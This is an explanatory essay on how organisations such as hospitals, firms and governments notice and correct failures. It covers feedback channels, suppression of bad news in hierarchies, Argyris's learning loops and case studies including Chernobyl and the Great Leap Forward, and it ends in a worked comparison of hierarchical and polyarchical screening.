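# How organisations detect and correct failures through feedback channels and external criticism

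## What does it take for an organisation to notice and correct a failure?

Organisational feedback is information about the results of an organisation's work that reaches the people who run it or work in it. Hospitals get it from incident forms and patients' complaints, manufacturers from returned goods, and government departments from auditors and the press. A feedback channel is any route that carries information about results or problems to someone able to act on it. Organisation theorists and economists have studied these channels for more than half a century, often because an organisation kept failing in a way that someone inside it already knew about. The same problem now arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

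Much of the vocabulary comes from Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of organisational behaviour, and his co-author Donald Schön. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, a chapter of their 1996 book, defines an error as an outcome that does not match what people expected. *Single and Double Loop Learning*, Robinson's encyclopaedia entry on their work, calls it a mismatch between intended and actual results. Robinson's definition covers more, because it includes problems that a firm expects but does not intend. If a manufacturer budgets for 3% of its kettles to break and 3% do, the breakages are errors only under Robinson's definition. A failure is an error that causes harm or loss, such as a kettle scalding someone or a patient getting worse. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a handle coming off while the kettle is empty.

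### The correction sequence

Correcting a failure takes several steps, usually by different people. Someone observes the problem and reports it. The report reaches a person with authority, who believes it and acts, and afterwards someone checks that the fix worked. Suppose a company sells an electric kettle whose handle works loose after about six months. The sequence can break at every step:

1. Nobody observes a pattern. Most owners throw the kettle away, and the repair technician who sees the fault every week takes it for ordinary wear.
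2. The technician suspects a design fault but does not report it. The returns form has boxes for "leak", "element" and "other", and a separate memo would take an evening.
3. The technician writes the memo, and a service manager boils it down to "returns slightly up" in a monthly summary. Researchers call this upward distortion, the softening, delay or omission of bad news on its way to superiors.
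4. The head of product reads the full memo and does not believe it, because the handle passed its laboratory test.
5. She believes it and does nothing. A redesign would miss the Christmas season.
6. The company fits a longer screw, and nobody compares returns before and after. The actual cause was a plastic that softens in steam.

An organisation in which every step works fairly well can still leave most of its failures uncorrected, because all six steps must succeed. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power).

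HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) examined how US hospitals recorded and responded to harms that the health department's inspector general had already identified among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The sample included 266 harm events, and 154 hospitals returned surveys about them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, which left 94 captured events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 48 captured events with enough information to follow, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

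If the other captured events went the same way, about 8% of the 266 harms led to any change. This figure is rough because events with poor records may well have fared differently. The more useful finding is that most harms were never investigated, though hospitals usually changed something when they did investigate. The changes included staff training, which can look finished once the course is held, whether or not it prevents anything.

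In many of the cases that hospitals missed, staff had not considered the event to be harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG attributes this largely to narrow definitions. Filling in the forms more diligently would not have caught these events, because staff were following a rule that was wrong. Bourne (2017), in *Black Box Thinking, or Learning from Failure*, a commentary on Matthew Syed's book about health care and aviation, mentions the same problem in professional language, where calling an error a "complication" obscures the fact that a failure occurred.

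### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Argyris and Schön built a theory around the difference between two kinds of correction. As Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning* summarises their 1978 book, single-loop learning is a correction that lets the organisation carry on with its present policies and objectives, while double-loop learning changes the underlying norms, policies and objectives.

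Argyris's standard illustration of single-loop and double-loop learning is a thermostat. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1977, reprinted 1982), it turns the heat on or off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. This is single-loop learning, because nothing in the process questions the setting. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) illustrates double-loop learning with a thermostat that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically. Argyris and Schön took the distinction from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, in whose example a change in the setting makes the system hold a new temperature. Ashby's example doesn't specify who changes the setting. In an organisation, it might be the managers, after some reflection, or a regulator or an angry public.

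The kettle company's longer screw is a single-loop correction. For a double-loop correction, the company might start by asking why it approves a handle after three simulated months in the laboratory when customers expect the kettle to last for years. Argyris and Schön (1996) used a stricter definition, counting a correction as double-loop only if it changed the organisation's values, so a new test that serves an old goal is still single-loop. The looser definition, which also counts changes to rules and assumptions, is easier to apply because an outsider can see whether a rule has changed but can only guess at values.

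Argyris and Schön's extended example is a chemical firm that set up a research division to produce growth. The division did its job, but some of its technologies would have taken the firm out of intermediate materials and into consumer goods, a business its managers did not know. The managers wanted both growth and predictable operations, and better research made the conflict worse. Argyris and Schön do not count it as learning if the chief executive simply overrules the opposing faction, or if the two sides reach a stalemate. If the managers find a kind of research that fits the existing business, they have found a single-loop answer to what looked like a double-loop problem. Double-loop learning requires them to ask why they want growth and predictability, and then to change those requirements or their priority.

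Double-loop learning is not good in itself. Argyris and Schön say the new values may be worse than the old, and for most faults a single-loop fix is enough. But organisations equip themselves for little else. Argyris argued in the 1977 article that information systems, quality control and even the audits of quality control all serve single-loop learning. He had watched the top managers of a large newspaper, whose dealings with each other were mostly win-lose contests, install a new structure and a tighter financial information system in the hope of calming things down. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, now hidden within the new system.

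### Defensive routines

People who could question a rule often have reasons not to. The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* defines defensive routines as habitual ways of interacting that protect people from threat or embarrassment but also prevent them from learning. Argyris traced these routines to a gap between the principles people say they hold and the ones they act on. Most people say they welcome criticism, but he found that in practice they try to stay in control, win, suppress negative feelings and look rational.

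His clearest case is a meeting at a leading management consultancy. A manager wanted his team to review a project that had satisfied the client but that he thought could have gone better. He invited an outside consultant whom the team trusted, agreed to record the discussion, and told everyone that they could discuss anything, including his own conduct. The team spent about three hours on his mistakes. When he then asked about theirs, they blamed the clients and the managers, and the best suggestion anyone had was to "promise less". They said they had not raised these complaints during the project because they did not want to alienate the client or seem to be whining.

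The manager had done much of what one would recommend for psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members won't be punished for admitting errors or raising problems. That was enough for people to criticise him, but it did not get anyone to examine their own part.

Staff who keep quiet about a failure also hide that they are doing so. In strategy+business' *An Interview with Chris Argyris*, Argyris describes a chief executive who learns after six months that a new policy has failed, and whose staff admit they knew within a couple of weeks. The staff could not discuss the policy, or admit that they couldn't discuss it. He and Schön doubted that an organisation in this state could diagnose itself, because its members would have to break its rules to do so.

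The 1978 theory grew out of four organisational cases, and Argyris wrote in the 1977 article that his model of blocked learning matched every organisation he and Schön had studied so far. A model that fits every case does little to explain why some organisations correct their failures and others do not. Argyris also gives two different explanations for why staff are not candid. In the interview he mainly blames faulty reasoning, because subordinates assume the boss will punish candour and never test the assumption. But they could lose their jobs by testing it. The 1977 article offers an explanation that doesn't depend on faulty reasoning. Senior managers judge distant work by abstract figures, and staff withhold or doctor information because they expect those judgements to be unjust. Training should help a good deal if the cause is faulty reasoning, but if staff are protecting themselves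 from unjust judgements, somebody has to change what happens to the people who speak.

### Exit and voice

Someone who sees a problem in an organisation can either leave or raise it with the people who could fix it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A customer exits by buying another brand of kettle, and an employee exits by resigning. Loyalty, the attachment a person feels to the organisation, influences which option they choose.

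An organisation learns more from voice, when customers complain, than from exit, when they leave. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's scheme, describes voice as rich in information and exit as an ambiguous signal, since falling sales do not show what displeased the customers. A customer who complains can say, for example, that the handle is the problem. But complaining takes effort, and the customer may get nothing for it.

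Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most forcefully. Washington Monthly gives the example of American public schools, where the parents who would have pressed hardest for reform moved their children to private schools. Hirschman suggested that managers of a "lazy monopoly" have an interest in leaving a small exit open for the critics who make them most uncomfortable.

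Hirschman recognised a limit to this argument, since a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Which effect is stronger depends on whether losing its critics hurts the organisation. It hurts a shop with close competitors, but a school with guaranteed funding may lose little when its critics leave, and their departure removes the pressure on it. Hirschman also came to think that he had underrated voice. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled having treated voice as a drain on time, effort and sometimes money, and argued that people can find this effort rewarding in itself, as when they take part in a cause.

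When an employee such as a technician resigns, the organisation loses their knowledge of the fault as well as their complaint. Argyris and Schön noticed this in research firms and software companies, where a lesson that only a few people know is lost when they leave.

### Four kinds of channel

Voice can travel by several routes, and they differ in who is in a position to stop the message.

| Channel | Who observes | Who hears | Who can suppress the message |
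|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | Staff, and the monitoring systems they run | A supervisor, a safety team, perhaps the board | Anyone between the reporter and the decision-maker |
| Whistleblowing: disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former insider | The insider | Someone who may be able to stop it, often a regulator, legislator or journalist | The employer, through dismissal or legal threats; the recipient, by ignoring it |
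| External criticism: public fault-finding by people outside the organisation's control | Journalists, researchers, customers, campaigners | The public, including investors and lawmakers | The organisation, by withholding evidence or threatening to sue; after publication, hardly anyone |
| Independent review: examination by people whose pay, appointment and freedom to publish do not depend on a favourable finding | Outside examiners with access to records or staff | Whoever commissioned the review, and the public if the examiners publish | Whoever controls the examiners' access |

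Internal reporting, whistleblowing and external criticism overlap in practice. A worried engineer may start with an internal report, become a whistleblower when nothing happens, and end up as the source for a newspaper's criticism. In general, though, the more detailed people's knowledge is, the easier they are to silence.

In the hospital study, it took an independent review to count the harms that hospitals had missed or had not reported externally. Hospitals relied on their own channels to report harm to outside bodies, and often did not report it. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and that hospitals had reported 5.

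The reviewers found the problem but could not make anyone fix it. The HHS inspector general recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, have its hospital inspectors prioritise a rule holding hospitals accountable for patient harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general's tracker lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented. The sequence failed at the fifth step, even though the observation was sound and the report reached the right office.

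Adding more channels does not guarantee that an organisation will notice and correct its failures, and it has drawbacks. Managers lose time to false alarms, and an insider who goes to a regulator may lose a career over a warning that turns out to be mistaken. The practical question for a hospital or an AI developer is which arrangements get accurate warnings to someone who will act on them, and what drawbacks those arrangements have.

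## Why does bad news fail to reach the top of a hierarchy?

A service manager may summarise a technician's memo about loose kettle handles as "returns slightly up" because the head of product cannot read every memo and somebody has to decide what to leave out. But the manager may also have left out the handle problem to protect a bonus, or because nobody at the company brings the head of product bad news. The head of product sees the same line in the monthly summary in each case. The remedy depends on the reason, because a longer summary form would help a manager who is short of space but not one who is afraid.

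### Screening

The economist Anthony Downs expected large organisations to lose information partly because attention is scarce. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he assumed that information takes time and money to collect and that an official can absorb only so much of it. He predicted that distortions would often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. Officials at the top could end up with a picture that was too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The paper only lists hypotheses, and the full theory appeared in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* restates one of the book's points, that information changes greatly when many officials condense it in turn.

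Reports lose information quickly as they move up a hierarchy because each official condenses what the previous one passed on. In a hierarchy of seven levels, a report from the bottom goes through six screenings. If each official passes on half of what arrives, the top receives one sixty-fourth of the original, or about 1.6%. That can be enough for a chief executive if it includes the most important facts, but officials have to judge importance with only part of the picture. One loose handle looks like wear and tear to a workshop supervisor who has no way of knowing that forty other workshops have had the same fault.

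Understating a problem has a similar effect to shortening a report. Suppose the kettle company's technicians find 1,000 loose handles in a quarter, and five managers in turn each reduce the number by 10% before passing it on. The first reports 900, the second 810, the third 729 and the fourth 656. The fifth tells the chief executive about 590, which is 59% of the original number (0.9 to the fifth power). Each manager could defend the 10% cut as rounding, or as allowing for customers who had dropped their kettles.

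Bad news can be lost on its way up a hierarchy even if nobody wants to suppress it. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes a 1967 article in which the economist Oliver Williamson argued that a firm would lose and distort information, in reports going up and instructions coming down, even if everyone in it had identical goals. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions turned into their opposites, while the participants believed they had left out only unessential matters.

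Real hierarchies can have many more than five levels. In *People on People on People*, Light (2017) counted the layers between front-line staff and the top of the US government in 2002. Nurses in veterans' hospitals reported through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve. Both groups had nineteen layers above them when Light included chiefs of staff and other informal gatekeepers. If each layer lost 10% of what reached it, 39% of a problem would survive nine layers, 28% would survive twelve and 14% would survive nineteen. These percentages only show what the 10% assumption implies, because Light did not measure what got lost in each layer.

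That assumption is open to dispute. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that errors add up in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that they must multiply, because an official can only garble the part of a message that is still correct. If each of five levels loses 10%, the two methods give total losses of 50% and 41%, a small difference. It matters more whether anyone corrects the errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think a copy can never be more faithful than the version it was copied from. This is true of Bartlett's drawings, where each person saw only the previous sketch, but a manager who doubts a report can telephone the technician to check it.

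A chief executive who knows that each of five levels shades the number of faults down by 10% can correct for it by dividing the reported figure by 0.59. This fails when the shading is uneven or its size is unknown, and it penalises honest managers by inflating an accurate report of 1,000 faults to nearly 1,700. It also cannot recover facts that were screened out, meaning left out of the report altogether.

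Cutting layers helps less than one might expect, because each remaining manager has to supervise more people. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five, but a manager with ten people has less time to find out what each of them knows. A flatter organisation therefore loses less information only if the extra layer would have lost more than the busier managers miss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated how the quality of communication changes over time, and concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, though they did not say how long this takes.

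Downs thought top officials needed duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the intermediate levels, so that they could check how much the official channels distorted information. A report is much more likely to get through when any one of several routes can carry it than when it must pass every level of a single chain, although the extra routes look wasteful on an organisation chart. They also create a political risk, because a subordinate with a direct line to top management can use it to report a fault but also to campaign for the supervisor's job.

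### Self-interest

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, attributed the problem partly to how staff are promoted in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he argued that a government office has no profit figures to show who is doing good work, so supervisors base promotions on flattery, seniority and popularity instead. Staff then have a reason to please their supervisors, whether or not it helps the office's work. Tullock also compared information passing through a bureaucracy to a game of whispers, in which the errors grow with the length of the chain.

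Tullock's argument applies to much of the private sector, although Mises Wire, a free-market outlet like Econlib, uses it to attack government bureaucracy. A firm's profits show how the whole firm is doing, but they are little help in judging one manager in its service department. Downs recognised this, and counted employees of the retailer Sears, Roebuck as bureaucrats if nobody could put a market value on their own output.

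Downs classifies officials by their motives. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, while "conservers" want to keep what they have. Others are loyal to a policy, to an organisation or to society as a whole, though they also seek power. A climber has reason to hide a failure that would block a promotion, and a conserver has reason to hide one that would bring in reformers. Someone devoted to a particular policy may exaggerate a problem that the policy would solve. Self-interest therefore distorts reports in both directions, making problems look smaller or larger than they are, and a chief executive who suspects it has to ask what each official would gain.

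The motives of pleasing a superior and defending one's own record often coincide. Understanding Society's *what boss wants to hear* (2018) recalls the journalist David Halberstam's account of the Vietnam War, in which the US Defense Department was under pressure to produce facts that fit what the president wanted to hear. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also wanted an assessment that matched the strategy they had recommended, so nobody in that chain stood to gain by reporting that it was failing.

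In 1962, William Read tested the effect of ambition on upward communication among 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors at three large companies. He compared how the two members of each pair judged the difficulty of the subordinate's work problems, and treated agreement as a sign of accurate reporting. The more subordinates wanted promotion, the less accurately they tended to report. Trust in the superior weakened this link but did not remove it, so an ambitious manager might still not tell a trusted boss about a difficulty.

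Read's measure cannot fully separate concealment from other causes of disagreement. A superior may hear all about a subordinate's problems and still disagree about them, perhaps because they seem easier to someone more senior. But a difference in perspective alone would not obviously explain why disagreement rises with ambition.

In field data and experiments, Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that mid-level managers passed less information up when they feared how superiors would evaluate them or felt they had no control over what happened next. A simple economic model they describe predicts that self-interest would lead managers to share more. Managers in the model share in the firm's profits and find it burdensome to evaluate ideas, so they should pass doubtful cases up for a second check to keep the firm from missing anything valuable. The prediction fails because the model leaves out how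 managers feel about a superior checking their work.

### Fear and habit

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even to someone who has no power over them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in a 1970 experiment. Participants learned that another participant should phone home about some news, which was either very good or very bad. They were much more likely to tell him that there was news, and what kind, when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

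The participants had not caused the bad news and the recipient could not have sacked them for it, so their reluctance to pass it on needs another explanation, such as not wanting to upset someone or be associated with bad news. Giving a stranger news about their family differs from reporting a safety problem to a manager, but the experiment suggests that hierarchy worsens a reluctance people already have.

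In 2000, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken explained how reluctance to speak up could spread through a whole organisation. They called the result organisational silence. In their theory, managers fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and build few channels for criticism. Employees compare experiences, and even those who have never spoken up conclude that doing so is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear no objections and take this as agreement.

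The 2000 article was theoretical. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common worry was that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Any employee can get that reputation, even though few organisations regularly dismiss people for raising concerns. The employees also feared damaging relationships at work, and some thought that nothing would change. Because a single occasion was enough to count towards the 85%, the interviews do not show how often employees kept quiet or what the consequences were. They are more useful for explaining why employees did so.

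James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked at where such worries come from in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), a set of four studies. An implicit voice theory is a taken-for-granted belief about when it is risky or improper to speak up. They identified five:

- The boss feels ownership of the present way of doing things and will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- One should not speak without solid data or a solution.
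- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages one's career.

These beliefs helped explain silence even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for differences in personality and workplace. This suggests that a new, friendlier boss may not hear much more than the old one, at least at first. The beliefs may also explain why the subordinates Argyris described never tested their fear of candour, since people are unlikely to test what they regard as ordinary good manners.

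The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is probably the most harmful to early detection. It sounds responsible, and managers often encourage it by asking staff to bring solutions instead of problems. But the technician with the kettle handles has only a suspicion, which somebody with access to the returns from forty workshops could check in an afternoon.

Sometimes the fear is well founded. Tourish's *Critical upward communication* describes how Sherron Watkins, a senior employee at the energy company Enron, took her concerns about its hidden losses to the chief executive, Ken Lay. Within days Lay asked the company's lawyers whether there were grounds for firing her. Enron also ranked its employees and removed those at the bottom, so up to half the workforce may have been at risk at any one time. At the retailer Marks & Spencer, where profits collapsed in the late 1990s,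 the chairman's direct subordinates later admitted that they had kept bad news from him because they feared his temper.

### When the bad news does arrive

Telling top managers that subordinates hide their disagreement may not be enough to make them act. Tourish and Robson, in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, surveyed 146 randomly selected employees of a European health-care organisation with 3,500 staff, interviewed 15 people and held six focus groups. Before starting, they explained to the senior management team how subordinates exaggerate their agreement with superiors. The managers all said that this was highly relevant, that they were determined to avoid it, and that their own staff felt free to speak.

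The staff disagreed, rating the amount of information they sent on important issues at 2.8 on a five-point scale and the amount they needed to send at 4.0. First-line managers, who see most of the daily problems, had the strongest desire to send more. In interviews and focus groups, people repeatedly called the senior team "control freaks" without being prompted.

The senior team refused to believe that the findings represented the staff's views. They objected that the sample was too small for such a large organisation, but the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many people are in it. A sample of 146 gives percentages accurate to about eight points either way. A statistician they consulted told them that the sample was sufficient, but they disregarded him. They accepted the favourable findings from the same survey without discussion. One manager took the phrase "control freaks"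 as a compliment to the team's high standards. A new member of the team privately agreed with the criticism but echoed her colleagues in the meeting. The team then suppressed the report.

This is a single organisation, and Tourish and Robson were describing the rejection of their own work, so a more detached observer might have told the story differently. The case is still useful because it illustrates a double standard that managers can apply without intending to deceive. If a manager examines bad news for flaws but accepts good news without checking it, the accepted evidence will be too favourable even when all the reports are honest. The team also worried that a discussion of the findings might become public. Downs had predicted a similar concern, arguing that top officials know how much of what goes on below them makes no sense in terms of the organisation's goals, and will go to great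 lengths to avoid attracting an outside investigation.

Managers may also sincerely believe that they hear plenty of criticism, and so see little reason to ask for more. Tourish and Robson cite a 1996 study by Baron in which managers reported many more instances of negative feedback than their subordinates did, though the two groups agreed about the amount of positive feedback. In *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues used data from 4,243 employees and found that views of a company's practices became less favourable further down the hierarchy. Bad news getting lost on its way up would produce this pattern, but so would practices that treat senior people better, as many do.

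### Westrum's three types of organisation

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, especially how they treat people who bring bad news. His typology, which he set out for health care in 2004, is popular in safety research.

| Type | What leaders care about most | Treatment of messengers | Response to failure | Response to new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
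| Pathological | Personal power | Punishes them | Looks for a scapegoat | Crushes them |
| Bureaucratic | Rules and departmental territory | Ignores them | Looks for the responsible party and a fair penalty | Treats them as a problem |
| Generative | The organisation's mission | Trains them to bring more | Investigates the causes | Tries them out |

Enron's treatment of Watkins fits the pathological type. The bureaucratic type is easier to overlook because nobody is punished. A hospital can thank a nurse for an incident form, file it correctly and do nothing about the incident. After this happens a few times, she will stop filling in the forms. This may discourage someone trying to get a fault corrected as much as a reprimand would.

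Westrum thought leaders created these cultures through what they rewarded and punished. The types are descriptions, however, and most organisations contain a mixture. For example, a hospital's surgical department may punish messengers while its pharmacy trains them. It is also unwise to let leaders classify their own organisation, since the senior team in Tourish and Robson's study would presumably have called theirs "generative".

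### The Great Leap Forward

China's Great Leap Forward is the most destructive case on record of officials sending false reports up a hierarchy. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged farms into large communes and expected much larger harvests. Local officials competed to report record crops. Understanding Society compares this to the reporting on Vietnam, where officials also told a confident leader what he wanted to hear. The government at first claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, and later accepted a figure of about 200 million. The state collected grain from the countryside for cities and export, and officials who had reported a huge surplus had to deliver it. Estimates of rural deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared.

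The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao in the summer of 1959. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed him and started a campaign against officials with similar doubts. Any provincial leader who had been thinking of reporting a bad harvest could see that he might be punished for it.

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen tested whether ambition made matters worse by comparing provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternate members could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought far greater privileges, whereas full members had little chance of rising further. Provinces led by alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, which corresponds to roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. Kung and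 Chen calculated that political rank alone accounted for about 17% of the excess death rate.

This is better evidence of self-interest than of false reporting. Kung and Chen measured how much grain officials took, and an ambitious official who knew the true harvest could still have taken too much.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, emphasise a different failure, the state's inflexible procurement of food. They found that the food left in the countryside would have been enough to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared evenly across regions, and that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the state set procurement in advance from expected production, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell.

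In a hypothetical example, two villages of equal size each want 100 tonnes of grain a year and need 65 to survive. The fertile village normally grows 200 tonnes, so the state plans to take the surplus of 100. The poor village normally grows 120, so the state plans to take 20. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, but the state still takes the planned amounts. The fertile village grows 160 tonnes, keeps 60 and starves. The poor village grows 96, keeps 76 and survives. They keep an average of 68 tonnes, which would have been enough for both to survive if split equally.

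No official in this example lied, so the inflexible-procurement account weakens the simple explanation that exaggerated reports caused the famine, though the two accounts are compatible. Exaggeration raises expected production, and fixed quotas stop anyone from correcting the mistake once the real harvest comes in. A government that cannot trust its officials' reports also has a reason to fix quotas in advance. Either honest reports or flexible quotas alone would have saved fewer people than both together.

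### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the bad news had reached people with authority but not the operators who needed it. Reactor 4 of the Soviet nuclear plant exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, at first relied on the Soviet account and put most of the blame on the operators. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to what the operators had not been told about it.

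The flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When operators inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed out water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. With many rods withdrawn, pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power. The operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn most of the rods when they pressed it.

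Engineers observed the effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same design at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the design organisation told other plants that it intended to restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The operating instructions did not explain that a minimum number of rods had to stay in the core for the shutdown system to work safely. Operators thought this number mattered mainly for controlling how power was distributed.

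INSAG-7 did not clear the operators, who had run the reactor in a state that the test plan had not foreseen and had disabled some of its protections. But people can't easily guard against a danger they have never heard of. The designers treated the rods as an engineering problem to fix in due course, so the observation at Ignalina reached the experts but went no further. A hierarchy that issues instructions without reasons is vulnerable to this failure, because the people at the bottom can't tell which rules they may bend for a test.

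### How authoritarian governments gather information

Rulers who suppress criticism still need to know what their officials are doing, and one solution is to pay officials to be honest. In Dixit's (2006) model, rulers can be badly informed because this is expensive. Only the bureaucrats know what it costs to provide a public good, such as a road, and they will overstate the cost unless the ruler lets them keep some extra income for telling the truth. A predatory ruler is less willing to give up that money and accepts worse public services instead.

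Public complaints are a relatively easy way for superiors to learn about local officials. China has long had offices for "letters and visits", where people can petition higher authorities about these officials. When a large number of petitions counts against local officials, they have an incentive to settle grievances early. They also have an incentive to stop petitioners from reaching the capital, and many have done so.

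A partly free press can also bring bad news to the top. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) modelled a dictator who uses newspapers to monitor bureaucrats, at the risk that citizens will also learn how bad the dictator is. In their model, a ruler with plenty of oil revenue depends less on competent officials and so allows less press freedom. They also found that the media within a country were less free when its oil wealth was greater, especially in countries that were not democracies. This fits the theory, although oil money could also reduce press freedom by paying for better censorship.

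Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) explains how a regime can limit the risk. In his model, the government lets journalists investigate lower-level officials but allows less reporting when social tension is high. It gains some of the benefits of a free press, while readers find it hard to tell how widespread discontent is. But this restricts criticism when there is most to criticise. The model also puts the central government's policies off limits, so this kind of reporting would have been of little use in 1959. A ruler can learn from it that a county chief is stealing grain, but is much less likely to learn that the grain quota is a mistake.

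Local officials can filter public complaints too. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, in *Concealing Corruption* (2018), compared complaints that citizens had posted publicly online with the internal reports that a Chinese monitoring agency had sent to higher-level officials. The agency systematically withheld complaints of corruption when they implicated lower-level officials or people connected to those officials through patronage. It mostly left the wrongdoing out of its reports, and seldom deleted posts or invented facts.

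The safest way for an official to hide bad news is to omit it. Every summary has to leave something out, so the official can always say that the item seemed minor, whereas a false statement can be disproved. The superiors could have caught the omission by reading some of the original posts on a public website, but they had set up an agency so that they would not have to read them.

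## When do several independent judgements beat a chain of command?

A second route for bad news, such as the public complaints that China's higher officials left to their monitoring agency, brings in more reports of real problems but also more groundless reports. Economists have worked out when this trade-off is worthwhile.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging people who judge proposals and sometimes get them wrong. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every proposal and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, so a proposal passes only if both approve. In a polyarchy, such as a market with two firms, a proposal that one firm rejects can go to the other, so one approval is enough.

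Suppose two screeners judge proposals independently, and each approves a given proposal with probability p. The hierarchy approves it only if both screeners do, which has probability p². The polyarchy approves it if the first screener does, or if the first rejects it and the second approves it, which has probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). If p is 0.7, the hierarchy approves the proposal 49% of the time and the polyarchy 91%. A polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good proposals but also more of the bad ones.

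The difference between the two formulas, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the screeners disagree. If they agree, the structure makes no difference to the outcome. Sah and Stiglitz used this to say when each structure does better. A polyarchy accepts every proposal with a mixed review and a hierarchy rejects every one, so the polyarchy wins if proposals with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. That is the case when

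α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂),

where α is the share of proposals that are good, z₁ is the gain from a good one, z₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a screener approves a good and a bad one.

Requiring everyone's agreement can make a company cautious about launching a product but reckless about handling warnings. If three managers must all approve a launch, any one of them can stop it. A warning is also a proposal, because it claims that a fault is real and that someone should act on it. If the same three managers must all endorse the warning, any one of them can suppress it.

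### A worked example

Suppose three people independently examine the same 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain a real fault. Each has a 70% chance of flagging a real fault and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound case. If a warning needs all three to endorse it, the group will on average warn about 3.4 of the 10 faults (0.7³ = 34.3%) and 1 of the 990 sound cases (0.1³ = 0.1%). If any one of them can raise a warning, the group will on average warn about 9.7 of the faults (1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%) and 268 of the sound cases (1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%).

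A middle course is a committee of n people that needs at least k approvals. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a general formula for the chance that such a committee approves a case. When two out of three must approve, the chance is 3p² − 2p³, where p is each member's chance of approving. If each member independently lets through 70% of real faults and 10% of sound cases, the committee lets through 78.4% of real faults and 2.8% of sound cases.

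| Who must endorse the warning | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Faults caught if judgement is shared half the time | False alarms if judgement is shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.4 | 1 | 5.2 | 50 |
| Any two | 7.8 | 28 | 7.4 | 63 |
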